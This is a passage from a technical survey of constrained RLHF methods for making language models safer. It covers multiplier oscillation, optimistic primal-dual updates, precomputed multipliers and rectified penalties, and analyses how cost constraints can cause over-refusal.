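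The evidence for oscillation in real language models is weaker than the theory. Dai and colleagues published a curve of λ only for the first round. The later rounds used an α four times as large, so we can infer little about their stability from that curve.

Du and colleagues keep λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the main version of their method, but they also report how λ changed in a version that starts from a model trained with λ fixed at 2 and then adapts λ for less than an hour. They observed a significant improvement over the fixed version. Such a short run from a sensible starting point is a good way to refine a model, but a weak test for oscillation.

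Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a game against an adversary that chooses the worst multiplier from a bounded set. They explain that alternating updates can cycle if the objective is not concave in the adversary's variable, because the adversary may then have several equally good choices. In ordinary constrained RLHF the objective is linear in λ, so this explanation does not apply.

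Their first algorithm could cause oscillation for a different reason. It takes several steps on the multiplier for each policy step, and with enough of them it finds the worst multiplier for the current policy. With a linear constraint, the worst multiplier is the maximum whenever the policy violates the limit and 0 whenever the cost is below it, so the multiplier would jump between these values as the policy crossed the limit. The convergence proof avoids this by assuming that the objective is strongly concave in the adversary's variable. The plain Lagrangian does not satisfy that assumption, but adding a small penalty on λ² would.

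Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on safety training for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The combined objective fell steadily and then levelled off. This is a sign of convergence, but the multiplier can still be changing while the objective stays level. For example, λ = 2 with a cost of 0.1 contributes as much to the objective as λ = 0.5 with a cost of 0.4.

For objectives that are not concave, they propose a second algorithm that keeps both players near a recent anchor point and evaluates gradients one step ahead. Its guarantee requires that the updates never point away from some solution, and applies to a randomly chosen iterate, not the last one. They tested the algorithm on a synthetic exploration task, not on a language model.

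### Optimistic updates

Looking one step ahead is also the idea behind Li and colleagues' remedy, the *optimistic primal-dual* method. The simplest form replaces the current gradient g_t with

2g_t − g_(t−1)

The update uses a prediction of the next gradient, which is the current gradient plus its latest change. If the violation falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the update uses 0.6. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the update uses −0.1, so the multiplier starts to fall before the cost has reached the limit, while a standard multiplier would still be rising.

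In the bilinear problem with ασ = 0.1, the prediction makes the iterates spiral inward instead of outward. The standard method increases the distance from the saddle point by 0.5% per step, while the optimistic method reduces it by 0.5%. After 630 steps, the distances are 23 and 0.04, respectively.

The full algorithm keeps two versions of the policy and two of the multiplier. Each iteration has four steps:

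1. Predict the next policy from the actual policy, using the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier from the actual multiplier, using the cost of the last predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier, using the cost of the new predicted policy.

The algorithm computes policy gradients only for the actual policy and needs only the costs of the predicted one, so it takes less computation than methods that compute gradients for both.

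Li and colleagues state two guarantees for the last iterate. Under the first, a combined measure of the distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ per iteration. This assumes that the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses and solve every policy step exactly. It also requires Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The second covers policies with parameters, such as neural networks, and allows for errors in each update. It guarantees only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on those errors.

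The KL penalty coefficient β affects both guarantees because ρ is at least η/(η + β), where 1/η is roughly the step size. As β approaches 0, this lower bound approaches 1 and the guarantees disappear. For a single constraint, the suggested η is three times the largest possible score. With scores up to 10 and β = 0.1, η is 30 and ρ is about 0.9967. The guaranteed bound would then fall only to 37% of its initial value over 300 iterations. For neural networks, the neighbourhood could be about 600 times the error term for a single update.

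The stated rate also appears too fast for some problems. Suppose the safety scores in the toy problem were a hundred times smaller, at −0.007 and 0.003. The limit on the policy would be the same, but the right multiplier would be 100 instead of 1. With the suggested settings, λ could rise by at most 0.0023 per iteration, so starting from 0 it could reach only 2.3 after 1,000 iterations, while the theorem would place it within 1 of its target by then. The proof uses an inequality that fails if the multiplier stays still for one iteration while away from its optimum. The optimistic method may well converge anyway, but its speed must depend on how strongly the constrained score responds to the policy, and the stated rate omits this.

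In the original toy problem, the optimistic method did converge, with the same step sizes of 0.6 that made the standard method oscillate. The linearised calculation agrees:

| Method | Change in distance per iteration |
|---|---|
| Standard, both variables updated at once | +2.3% |
| Standard, λ updated after the policy | −1.5% |
| Optimistic | −5.8% |

Prediction therefore helps considerably here, even compared with the better version of the standard method.

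Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round, using a dataset with about 27,000 training prompts. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable:

| Setting | Safe RLHF | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.00000965 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate of the value functions | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
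| Step size of λ | 0.01 or 0.04 | 0.5 |

The step size for λ was at least 12 times as large as in Safe RLHF. If the update includes a factor of λ, as Safe RLHF's does, a constant constraint violation of 1 would raise λ from 1 to more than five million in four steps.

Under these conditions, the optimistic method satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard method ended with worse safety. The optimistic model also scored better on reward and safety in the final evaluation. The paper plots these results but doesn't quantify the differences in its discussion. The scores came from learned reward and cost models, so they don't show whether people would find the responses safer.

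The experiment supports a narrower claim than the theory because it used the prediction 2g_t − g_(t−1) only in the multiplier update and updated the policy with ordinary PPO-style steps. The prediction equals g_t plus the latest change in g. Over many steps, those changes add up to the current gradient, apart from a constant, so the multiplier responds to the present violation as well as the sum of past ones. PID methods add this same response to the present violation, called the proportional term, to damp a multiplier.

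Prediction also amplifies noise. If the errors in successive cost measurements are independent, 2g_t − g_(t−1) has √5 ≈ 2.2 times the standard deviation of g_t. With small batches, this extra noise could cancel some of the benefit.

The results suggest that prediction lets a developer use larger step sizes before training becomes unstable, but they don't show that it improves on a standard multiplier with a suitable step size. A fairer test would tune the step size separately for each method and plot λ and the mean cost over several seeds, in runs long enough to contain many cycles. If λ oscillates, a developer can try simpler remedies first, such as lowering its step size, capping it and measuring cost on the newest policy.

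## Methods that fix or precompute the multiplier

A multiplier λ that stays constant while the language model trains cannot oscillate, but choosing its value is difficult. The KL penalty makes the choice easier because it leads to a formula for the best policy at any λ. With this formula, a developer can estimate that policy's mean cost using only samples from the reference policy, and so can search for the right λ before training the language model.

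### A convex function of λ

For a fixed λ, the best policy is the closed-form solution from the background section, with r − λc in place of r:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r − λc − β·log(π_λ/π_ref) = β·log Z_λ(x)

The left side is what the Lagrangian averages, apart from the constant λb. The right side is the same for every response to a prompt. The best value of the Lagrangian is therefore

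g(λ) = β·E[log Z_λ(x)] + λ·b

where the average is over prompts. The policy has dropped out, and λ is the only unknown. (The last column of the table with three values of λ in the background section lists values of this function.)

As λ rises, each term of Z_λ(x) changes at a rate of −c/β times its own size. Adding up these changes gives the slope of g, and repeating the step gives its curvature:

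g′(λ) = b − E[c], with the average taken under π_λ

g″(λ) = (1/β) × the variance of c among π_λ's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts

The slope of g is the slack in the constraint, which is negative when the best policy exceeds the cost limit and zero when the policy meets it exactly. A variance cannot be negative, so g is convex and the mean cost never rises as λ rises. If the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, the constraint has no effect and the right multiplier is 0.

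A prompt with two possible responses shows how this works. The cautious response has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the risky one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3. The reference policy chooses each half the time, with β = 1 and b = 0. If p is the probability of the risky response, the mean cost is 4p − 1, so p can be at most 0.25. Latham and Moharrami point out that, with two candidates, the log-odds shift by the difference in combined score divided by the KL coefficient. Here that means

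log(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 4λ

At p = 0.25 the left side is −1.099, so λ = 0.775.

Real problems have no such shortcut, but bisection works because the mean cost only falls as λ rises:

| λ tried | P(risky) | Mean cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 2.52 | Too low |
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.52 | Too high |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.00 | Too low |
| 0.75 | 0.269 | 0.08 | Too low |
| 0.875 | 0.182 | −0.27 | Too high |

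Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate λ to within 0.001.

The curvature measures how much an error in λ changes the mean cost. At the solution it is 3, so a multiplier that is off by 0.1 moves the mean cost by about 0.3. A weak KL penalty requires a very accurate multiplier. With β = 0.1, the right λ is 0.527 and the curvature is 30, and a λ that is too low by 0.1 gives a mean cost of 2.79, almost as high as always choosing the risky response.

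### Setting λ from reference samples

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turn this into a two-stage method. In the first stage, they sample responses from the reference policy and score each for reward and safety. They estimate π_λ's mean cost by weighting each response by exp((r − λc)/β), so trying a new λ takes only arithmetic on the same samples. They then minimize g by gradient descent. In the second stage, they align the language model once, with λ fixed. The method has two versions, MoCAN for learned reward and safety models and PeCAN for preference data.

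The constraint requires the new model to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen margin, instead of meeting an absolute limit. The arbitrary zero point of the safety scores then doesn't matter, because adding an offset to all the scores for a prompt leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged. The theory assumes that safety scores are bounded and that some policy exceeds every margin.

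Gradient descent converged quickly for several margins, using 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues report that the calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well. The method takes about as much computation as ordinary alignment, and a developer can reuse the scored samples to calculate λ for a different margin or β.

Latham and Moharrami study the case where two groups of people supply the comparisons, such as the main users and a group that the developers want to protect. Learned scores contain errors, so a policy that appears to meet the limit may violate it. Their conservative algorithm tightens the limit by the largest plausible error and then uses bisection, always keeping an endpoint that satisfies the tightened limit. If the costs in the two-response example could be wrong by 0.2, the algorithm would aim for a mean cost of −0.2, which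 lowers p to 0.20 and raises λ to 0.847. If it finds no policy that meets the tightened limit, it stops and reports the failure.

The guarantee requires exact averages under π_λ, which are practical to compute for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text. The experiment therefore had a policy choose between the two responses in each of about 74,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project's data, maximising safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. The mean helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, which was 0.0006 below the floor, and the safety score also rose. On about 7,000 test pairs, mean helpfulness was above the floor. The experiment required no language model training, but the scores came from the same learned models that set λ. It also used a heuristic step size and an averaged multiplier, so the guarantees do not cover it.

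In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, calibrates λ by bisection and then applies it while the model generates text. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. Other versions adjust the probability of each token. Chittepu and colleagues describe those only as a heuristic, because the exact formula would require summing over all possible continuations.

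Best-of-N does not reproduce π_λ exactly either. In the two-response example, the cautious response scores higher at λ = 0.775, so best-of-8 returns the risky one only when all eight samples are risky, which is 0.4% of the time. π_λ returns it 25% of the time. The match was better in practice for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, where the mean cost of best-of-N responses crossed the limit close to the calibrated λ.

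Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but their bound is too loose to use for choosing a sample size. With rewards and costs up to 5, λ up to 2 and β = 1, getting just one of the bound's terms below 1 would take more than 10⁵² responses per prompt.

The main test used 1,024 prompts, Llama 3.2 3B and a calibrated λ of 0.6. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO, a preference-training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. Safe RLHF was also best when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, but best-of-N scored about the same with λ at 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this similarity to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That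 is plausible, but the result could also mean that the cost model's distinctions matter less than its scores suggest. LARA requires no training, but every user request requires N responses and two scores for each.

### Preference training in steps

The formula for π_λ contains exp((r − λc)/β), which is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). This lets SACPO, a method from Wachi and colleagues, align a model for one aim at a time. SACPO first trains for helpfulness with a KL coefficient of β, then uses the resulting model as the reference policy and trains for safety with a coefficient of β/λ. In the two-response example, the first step raises the log-odds of the risky response from 0 to 2 and its probability to 88%. The safety step, with a coefficient of 1.29, lowers the log-odds by 3.10 and the probability to 25%, the same result as training for both aims at once.

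In theory the order of the steps does not matter, and each step can use its own data and algorithm. Wachi and colleagues used DPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They started from Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 judge helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts. SACPO models trained first for helpfulness and then for safety with DPO beat Safe RLHF on both measures. With only 83 harmlessness prompts, though, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results, which Wachi and colleagues could not fully explain.

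SACPO gives no rule for finding λ and instead tests many values of β/λ. A poor choice could lead to large errors, because the paper's error bounds grow exponentially with 2B/β times the error in λ, where B limits the size of the scores. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in λ contributes a factor of 7.4, and an error of 0.5 contributes 22,000. These are worst cases, but they are consistent with the high curvature at small β.

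The P-SACPO variant reduces the computation needed to search for λ by training one model with a deliberately high λ and averaging its parameters with those of the helpfulness-trained model. This should work because log π_λ is linear in λ, apart from a normalising constant, so averaging the two models' log-probabilities would give exactly the policy for an intermediate λ. Averaging parameters only approximates that policy, but trying another intermediate λ takes almost no computation.

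Du and colleagues arrive at nearly the same training step from a different direction. Their primal-dual DPO also trains a model for helpfulness first, then uses its log-probabilities as a substitute for a reward model while training on safety comparisons. Written out, their loss for a pair in which y_s is the safer response and y_u the less safe one is

−log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_u)/π_r(y_u))])

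where π_r is the helpfulness-trained model. The original reference policy cancels, which leaves the same loss as SACPO's when it uses DPO for the safety step. Du and colleagues measured better results than SACPO's, so the difference must come from something other than the loss, such as the starting model, λ or the training settings.

They too used Alpaca-7B, and evaluated it with Safe RLHF's first reward and cost models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, their models did better than all the others tested, including PeCAN and Beaver-v3. On the Safe RLHF test set, the versions with λ fixed at 2, 3 or 4 did about as well as P-SACPO and worse than Beaver-v3, which had three rounds of new data. The fixed versions ran on a single GPU, while the version that went on to adapt λ used four and did better than P-SACPO.

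*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) presents C-DPO, which alternates between complete training runs and updates to the multiplier λ. For each λ, C-DPO scores the responses in the dataset with r − λc, generates new preference labels from those scores, and runs DPO. It then measures the new model's mean cost, updates λ and starts again. The theory assumes that the relabelled dataset is large enough to determine r − λc and that DPO fits it perfectly.

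They tested it with Llama 2 7B and a cost limit of 0, generating five responses to each of 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 achieved a much higher reward than Beaver-v1 while meeting the cost limit, but the comparison is less reliable because Beaver-v1 started from a different model, Alpaca-7B. Costs varied widely around their means, with a reported spread of 16.7 at λ = 0.4. If they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of that model's responses would have costs above 0. C-DPO needs a full DPO run for every λ, in addition to trained reward and cost models.

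### A penalty that only has to be large enough

The methods above need an accurate λ because λ·c rewards the model for lowering its cost even when the constraint is already satisfied. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove that incentive. They maximise

mean reward − λ·max(0, E[c] − b)

and also keep the usual KL penalty. The cost term disappears once the mean cost is within the limit.

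In the two-response example, a λ of 1 in the ordinary Lagrangian lowers p to 0.12, well below what the limit requires. With the rectified penalty, the optimum is p = 0.25, exactly at the limit, whether λ is 1 or 10. Any λ above 0.775 works, because the penalty for crossing the limit then outweighs the gain. More generally, in the convex problem, a penalty weight above the right Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint exactly, so a developer needs only an upper bound on that multiplier.

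Pandit and colleagues prove a different condition, which does not involve the multiplier. The best policy under the constraint incurs no penalty, so the penalty on the best policy under the penalised objective cannot exceed that policy's advantage in reward. They conclude that the mean cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, the advantage can be as large as 2·R_max, so the condition should be λ ≥ 2·R_max/ε. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200 to meet this condition. They chose a moderate λ by trial, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover their trained model.

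Training with a fixed penalty is also somewhat uneven near the limit, because the cost gradient switches on when the measured mean is above b and off when it is below. With λ = 5 in the example, the gradient would have to be on for about 15% of the steps to have the same average effect as a multiplier of 0.775. Noisy batches would make the switching erratic.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model as well. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, partly because they found that Safe RLHF's cost model overreacts to words such as "dangerous". Human judges then compared the resulting language model with three others on 1,172 prompts:

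| Opponent | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| SACPO | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| P-SACPO | 57.4% | 51.3% |

The advantage in harmlessness over SACPO and P-SACPO is small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new cost model alone could account for the gains. Without a multiplier update, each PPO run is slightly simpler than in Safe RLHF, but trying several penalties takes several runs.

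### When the assumptions fail

The methods differ in whether the trained model's measured cost can still change the weight on safety:

| Method | Source of λ | Language model training | Does measured cost change the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot dualization | Reference samples | One alignment run | No |
| LARA | Reference samples | None | No |
| SACPO | Trial of several values | One helpfulness run, one safety run per value | Only through the choice of a finished model |
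| C-DPO | Multiplier updates | One run per value | Yes, between runs |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive | Multiplier updates | Two runs and a short refinement | Yes |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Trial of several values | One run per value | Yes, the penalty switches on and off |

A precomputed λ is correct for the policy given by the formula, but Li and colleagues object that a neural network may be unable to reach that policy. Suppose training in the two-response example achieves only three quarters of the intended change in log-odds. At λ = 0.775, the probability of the risky response then falls to 30% instead of the intended 25%, and the mean cost is 0.22, above the limit. An online multiplier would keep rising while the cost was too high and settle at 0.866, where this imperfect training meets the limit. There is some evidence of such shortfalls in practice. Wachi and colleagues found that the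 order of SACPO's two steps sometimes changed the results noticeably, which could not happen if each step reached the policy given by its formula.

Reference samples can also miss responses that become common later. A response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times has only a 1.3% chance of appearing among 128 samples. If its value of r − λc is 10 higher than that of the alternatives and β = 1, the best policy writes it 69% of the time. The calibration would almost certainly miss its cost, while an online multiplier would adjust as soon as the policy began to produce it.

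This helps only if the cost model scores the harm correctly. Suppose the true cost of the risky response is 5 but the cost model gives it 3. Both a precomputed and an online multiplier lead to p = 0.25, where the measured mean cost is 0 but the true mean cost is 0.5. If the cost model overestimates the harm instead, λ is too high. When Pandit and colleagues checked 1,000 of Safe RLHF's responses, Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 94 as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Feedback from the same cost model cannot correct such errors, but asking people to judge the current language model's responses could. Du and colleagues' theoretical algorithm does this. Latham and Moharrami's tightened limit allows for errors of a known size, but their method for calculating that size assumes that a fixed set of text features can express the true scores.

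A change in prompts causes problems for every method. If half the calibration prompts are ordinary questions on which every response costs −1, and the other half resemble the example, the right λ is 0.5. On the risky prompts alone, that multiplier gives a mean cost of +1. Online updating has no advantage once training ends, because measured cost no longer changes the deployed model. LARA adapts most easily, since a new λ takes effect without retraining. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values. This guards against an unlucky sample of prompts, but not against kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

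Online updating is therefore best justified when training doesn't achieve the result the formula predicts, or when the policy produces text that the reference samples did not cover. Li and colleagues accept that such updates can be unstable and propose optimistic steps to reduce the instability. Wachi and colleagues instead argue that developers should not adjust λ during training at all, because measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy.

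Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Du and colleagues did in their short adaptive run. A developer could set the starting value of λ from reference samples, then correct it in small steps using the measured cost. Because λ would start closer to its final value, it could change slowly enough to avoid large swings.

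## When constraints make a model too conservative

A multiplier can settle at the right value for a badly chosen limit, and the model may then refuse harmless requests. Dai and colleagues knew that a refusal can count as safe even when it is useless, so they wanted a model that was also "willing to respond". People use "conservative" for three conditions, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

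A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but this does not make the model safe. In the two-response example from the previous section, λ = 0.775 met the cost limit of 0 at β = 1. At β = 10, the same λ gives the risky response a probability of 47%, barely below the reference policy's 50%, and the mean cost is 0.89. Meeting the limit at this β would require λ = 3.25.

In *over-refusal*, the model declines harmless requests because refusing lowers its measured cost. The multiplier may be too high for the limit, or the limit may be too strict.

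Because measured costs contain errors, developers deliberately add a *safety margin* by training to a stricter limit than the one they need. They accept some loss of helpfulness in return for more confidence that the model meets the real limit.

| Condition | Training logs | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Large β | Low divergence; reward and cost stay near their initial values; λ may keep rising | Responses resemble the starting model's, including its harmful ones |
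| Over-refusal, λ too high | Mean cost stays well below the limit while λ is clearly positive | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Over-refusal, limit too strict | Mean cost equals the limit and λ is steady | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Safety margin | Mean cost is below the required limit by a planned amount | Repeated runs meet the required limit, perhaps with less helpfulness |

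An overly strict limit is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the training log looks normal. An evaluation with only risky prompts won't reveal it either, since it counts every refusal as a success.

### One limit, too strict and too lax

Suppose the cost model assigns −2 to helpful, harmless answers and −6 to refusals, and the mean cost must not exceed −3. A model that always answers has a mean cost of −2 and violates the limit. To comply, it must refuse a quarter of the time, even though none of its answers was harmful. Lowering the limit to −4 would raise the share of refusals to half.

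The multiplier produces these refusals as follows. Let a helpful answer have a reward of 2 and a refusal a reward of 0, with β = 1 and a reference policy that refuses 5% of the time. The best policy for each λ is then:

| λ | Harmless requests refused | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | −2.03 |
| 0.5 | 5% | −2.20 |
| 0.96 | 25% | −3.00 |
| 1.5 | 74% | −4.97 |
| 2 | 96% | −5.82 |

Now suppose that 90% of another model's responses have a cost of −5 and the other 10% are harmful, with a cost of +4. The mean cost is −4.1, so this model comfortably meets the limit, while the model that never writes harmful responses does not. The second model would still meet the limit if 22% of its responses were harmful.

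Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the second problem "safety compensation". To demonstrate it, they started with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under a limit on the mean did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied that constraint.

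### Where excess caution comes from

The mix of prompts, like the limit itself, can cause over-refusal. Suppose a model with the costs above refuses every risky prompt, at −6, and answers every harmless one, at −2. If a quarter of the prompts are risky, the mean cost exactly meets the limit of −3. If only 10% are risky, the mean is −2.4, and the model must also refuse one in six harmless requests to reach −3. If half are risky, the mean is −4, and the model could give harmful answers, at +4, to one in five risky prompts and still meet the limit. Adding safety prompts can therefore make the same limit more permissive. Dai and colleagues changed the mix between rounds by adjusting the shares of four groups: prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well, those it did not handle well, and prompts from red-teaming.

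A multiplier can also stay high after a violation has ended, because λ takes time to fall and a tanh function can slow its fall further. If training stops while λ is 1.5, the model in the table above refuses 74% of harmless requests, although a λ of 0.96 would meet the limit.

The cost model may also misjudge harmless text. Pandit and colleagues argue that harmlessness rankings cause this by design, because one of two safe responses must rank as more harmful. In their toy example, the safer response has a cost of −0.9 and each safety label comes with two comparisons. The less safe response then gets a cost of about +0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe. But Safe RLHF's published loss includes a safety label for both responses in every comparison, so each label comes with only one comparison. At that ratio, the less safe response gets a cost of −0.45, halfway between the safer response's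 cost and zero. The rankings therefore raise the costs of harmless answers toward zero but not above it, which is still enough to make refusals look better than useful answers.

Pandit and colleagues' examples show how alarming words can raise a response's cost score. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. Human reviewers called the response safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model gave it 0.80 and classified it as unsafe. The model even gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

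Such errors have a large effect on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. If the cost model scores the helpful answer in the earlier table at +1 instead of −2, the best policy at λ = 0.96 refuses 86% of the time instead of 25%.

It is less clear how common these errors are. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model identified all 534 unsafe responses but also classified 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its accuracy was therefore 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues measured between 84.5% and 95.6% for their cost models. The examples make sensitivity to keywords plausible, but a shifted cut-off could also explain the high error rate, because all the errors are in one direction. Pandit and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own cost model.

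### Penalising each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), aims for a cost of at most 0 on nearly every response. It maximises

E[r − λ·max(0, c)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The fixed penalty from the previous section, max(0, E[c] − b), averages the costs first, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging. For the model with 10% harmful responses, the average violation is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, however safe the other responses are. In the other illustration, neither helpful answers, at a cost of −2, nor refusals, at −6, incur a penalty, so refusing has no advantage.

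In each batch, RePO divides the responses by their cost. Responses with a cost of 0 or below train the policy on the reward advantage alone. The others train it on Safe RLHF's combined advantage for reward and cost. The weight then changes by the rule

λ ← min(λ + α·(average of max(0, c)), λ_max)

λ can only rise, until it reaches its cap. Peng and colleagues explain that it is not an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. An average of non-negative violations can never be below zero, so Slater's condition fails, and there may be no finite λ that removes every unsafe response. In the three-response example from the background section, the harmful response C still has a probability of 16% at λ = 1 and 0.006% at λ = 5. Under the limit on the mean, its probability was 33%.

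Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the released Safe RLHF and SACPO models as the Alpaca baselines. The first three result columns come from Safe RLHF's first reward and cost models. The last column comes from GPT-4, partly on different prompts.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Mean cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
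| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF result for Llama, low-cost responses compensate for unsafe ones. The mean cost is almost 7 below zero, but 23% of the responses have costs above zero. RePO produced a larger share of safe responses with both models, and its reward did not fall. GPT-4's judgments support the gain in safety, which matters because the other scores came from the same reward and cost models used to train RePO.

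RePO's λ never falls, so its final weight on unsafe responses may have been higher than in Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues regard the comparison between the two methods as a test of the rectified penalty alone. A run with the rectified penalty and a constant λ would separate the two effects.

RePO also depends heavily on where the cost model puts zero, the threshold between safe and unsafe answers. If a harmless answer gets a cost of +1 because it mentions poison, RePO penalises it, lower costs on other responses cannot offset the penalty, and the penalty weight never falls. RePO therefore removes the incentive to refuse only where the cost model scores the helpful answer as safe.

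### A safety margin and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the mean but allow for sampling error. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces

(mean cost) + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ b

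The trained model must then pass a safety test on the held-out prompts. The algorithm uses Student's t-distribution to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost, and returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the original model. If δ is 0.1, the method should have at most a 10% chance of returning a model that violates the limit.

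K has one term for the size of the training batch and another for the size of the test set. The researchers multiplied the batch term by 4 and the test-set term by 2, partly because a training run checks the constraint so often that the model may satisfy it by luck. With batches of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69. The final test adds 0.02 standard deviations to the mean, so the training margin is more than 30 times as large as the test requires.

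That margin can cause over-refusal. In the illustration with helpful answers at −2 and refusals at −6, a limit of −3 on the mean required 25% refusals. With K = 0.69, the model has to refuse about 59% of the time, because mixing answers and refusals also increases the standard deviation. If the limit were 0, the model could answer everything, since the costs would all be −2 and the margin would be zero.

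The margin helps with the opposite problem. The model with 10% harmful responses has a standard deviation of 2.7, so its adjusted cost is −2.24, above the training limit of −3. It would still pass the final test, with an upper bound of about −4.05 on its mean cost. The test's high-confidence guarantee applies only to the average, not to individual responses, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

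Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on harmlessness rankings, leaving out the terms that use safety labels. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a pass at b = 0 has no clear meaning.

The researchers tested the guarantee with Qwen2-1.5B, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts. None of 30 trials returned a model that violated the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all 30 trials only 4% of the time, so this is reasonable support for the guarantee. In a separate test with Llama 3.2 3B, with one run for each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. This is expected because HC-RLHF aims below the stated limit, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a lower target.

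The margin did not seem to reduce helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 found the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It found the HC-RLHF version more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A tighter limit cannot improve the best possible value of reward minus the KL penalty, but the reward alone could rise if safer responses also tend to be more helpful. Alternatively, one run may have trained better than the other.

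### Limits on the whole cost distribution

A third approach compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of the reference policy. The *quantile* Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.9) marks the start of the worst tenth. If every quantile of the new model's costs is at or below the reference policy's, its costs are lower in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. A model that made its safe responses safer but its harmful ones worse would not meet this condition.

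Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a method called RAD on this idea. Strict dominance is hard to enforce, so they require

average over q of w(q)·max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ

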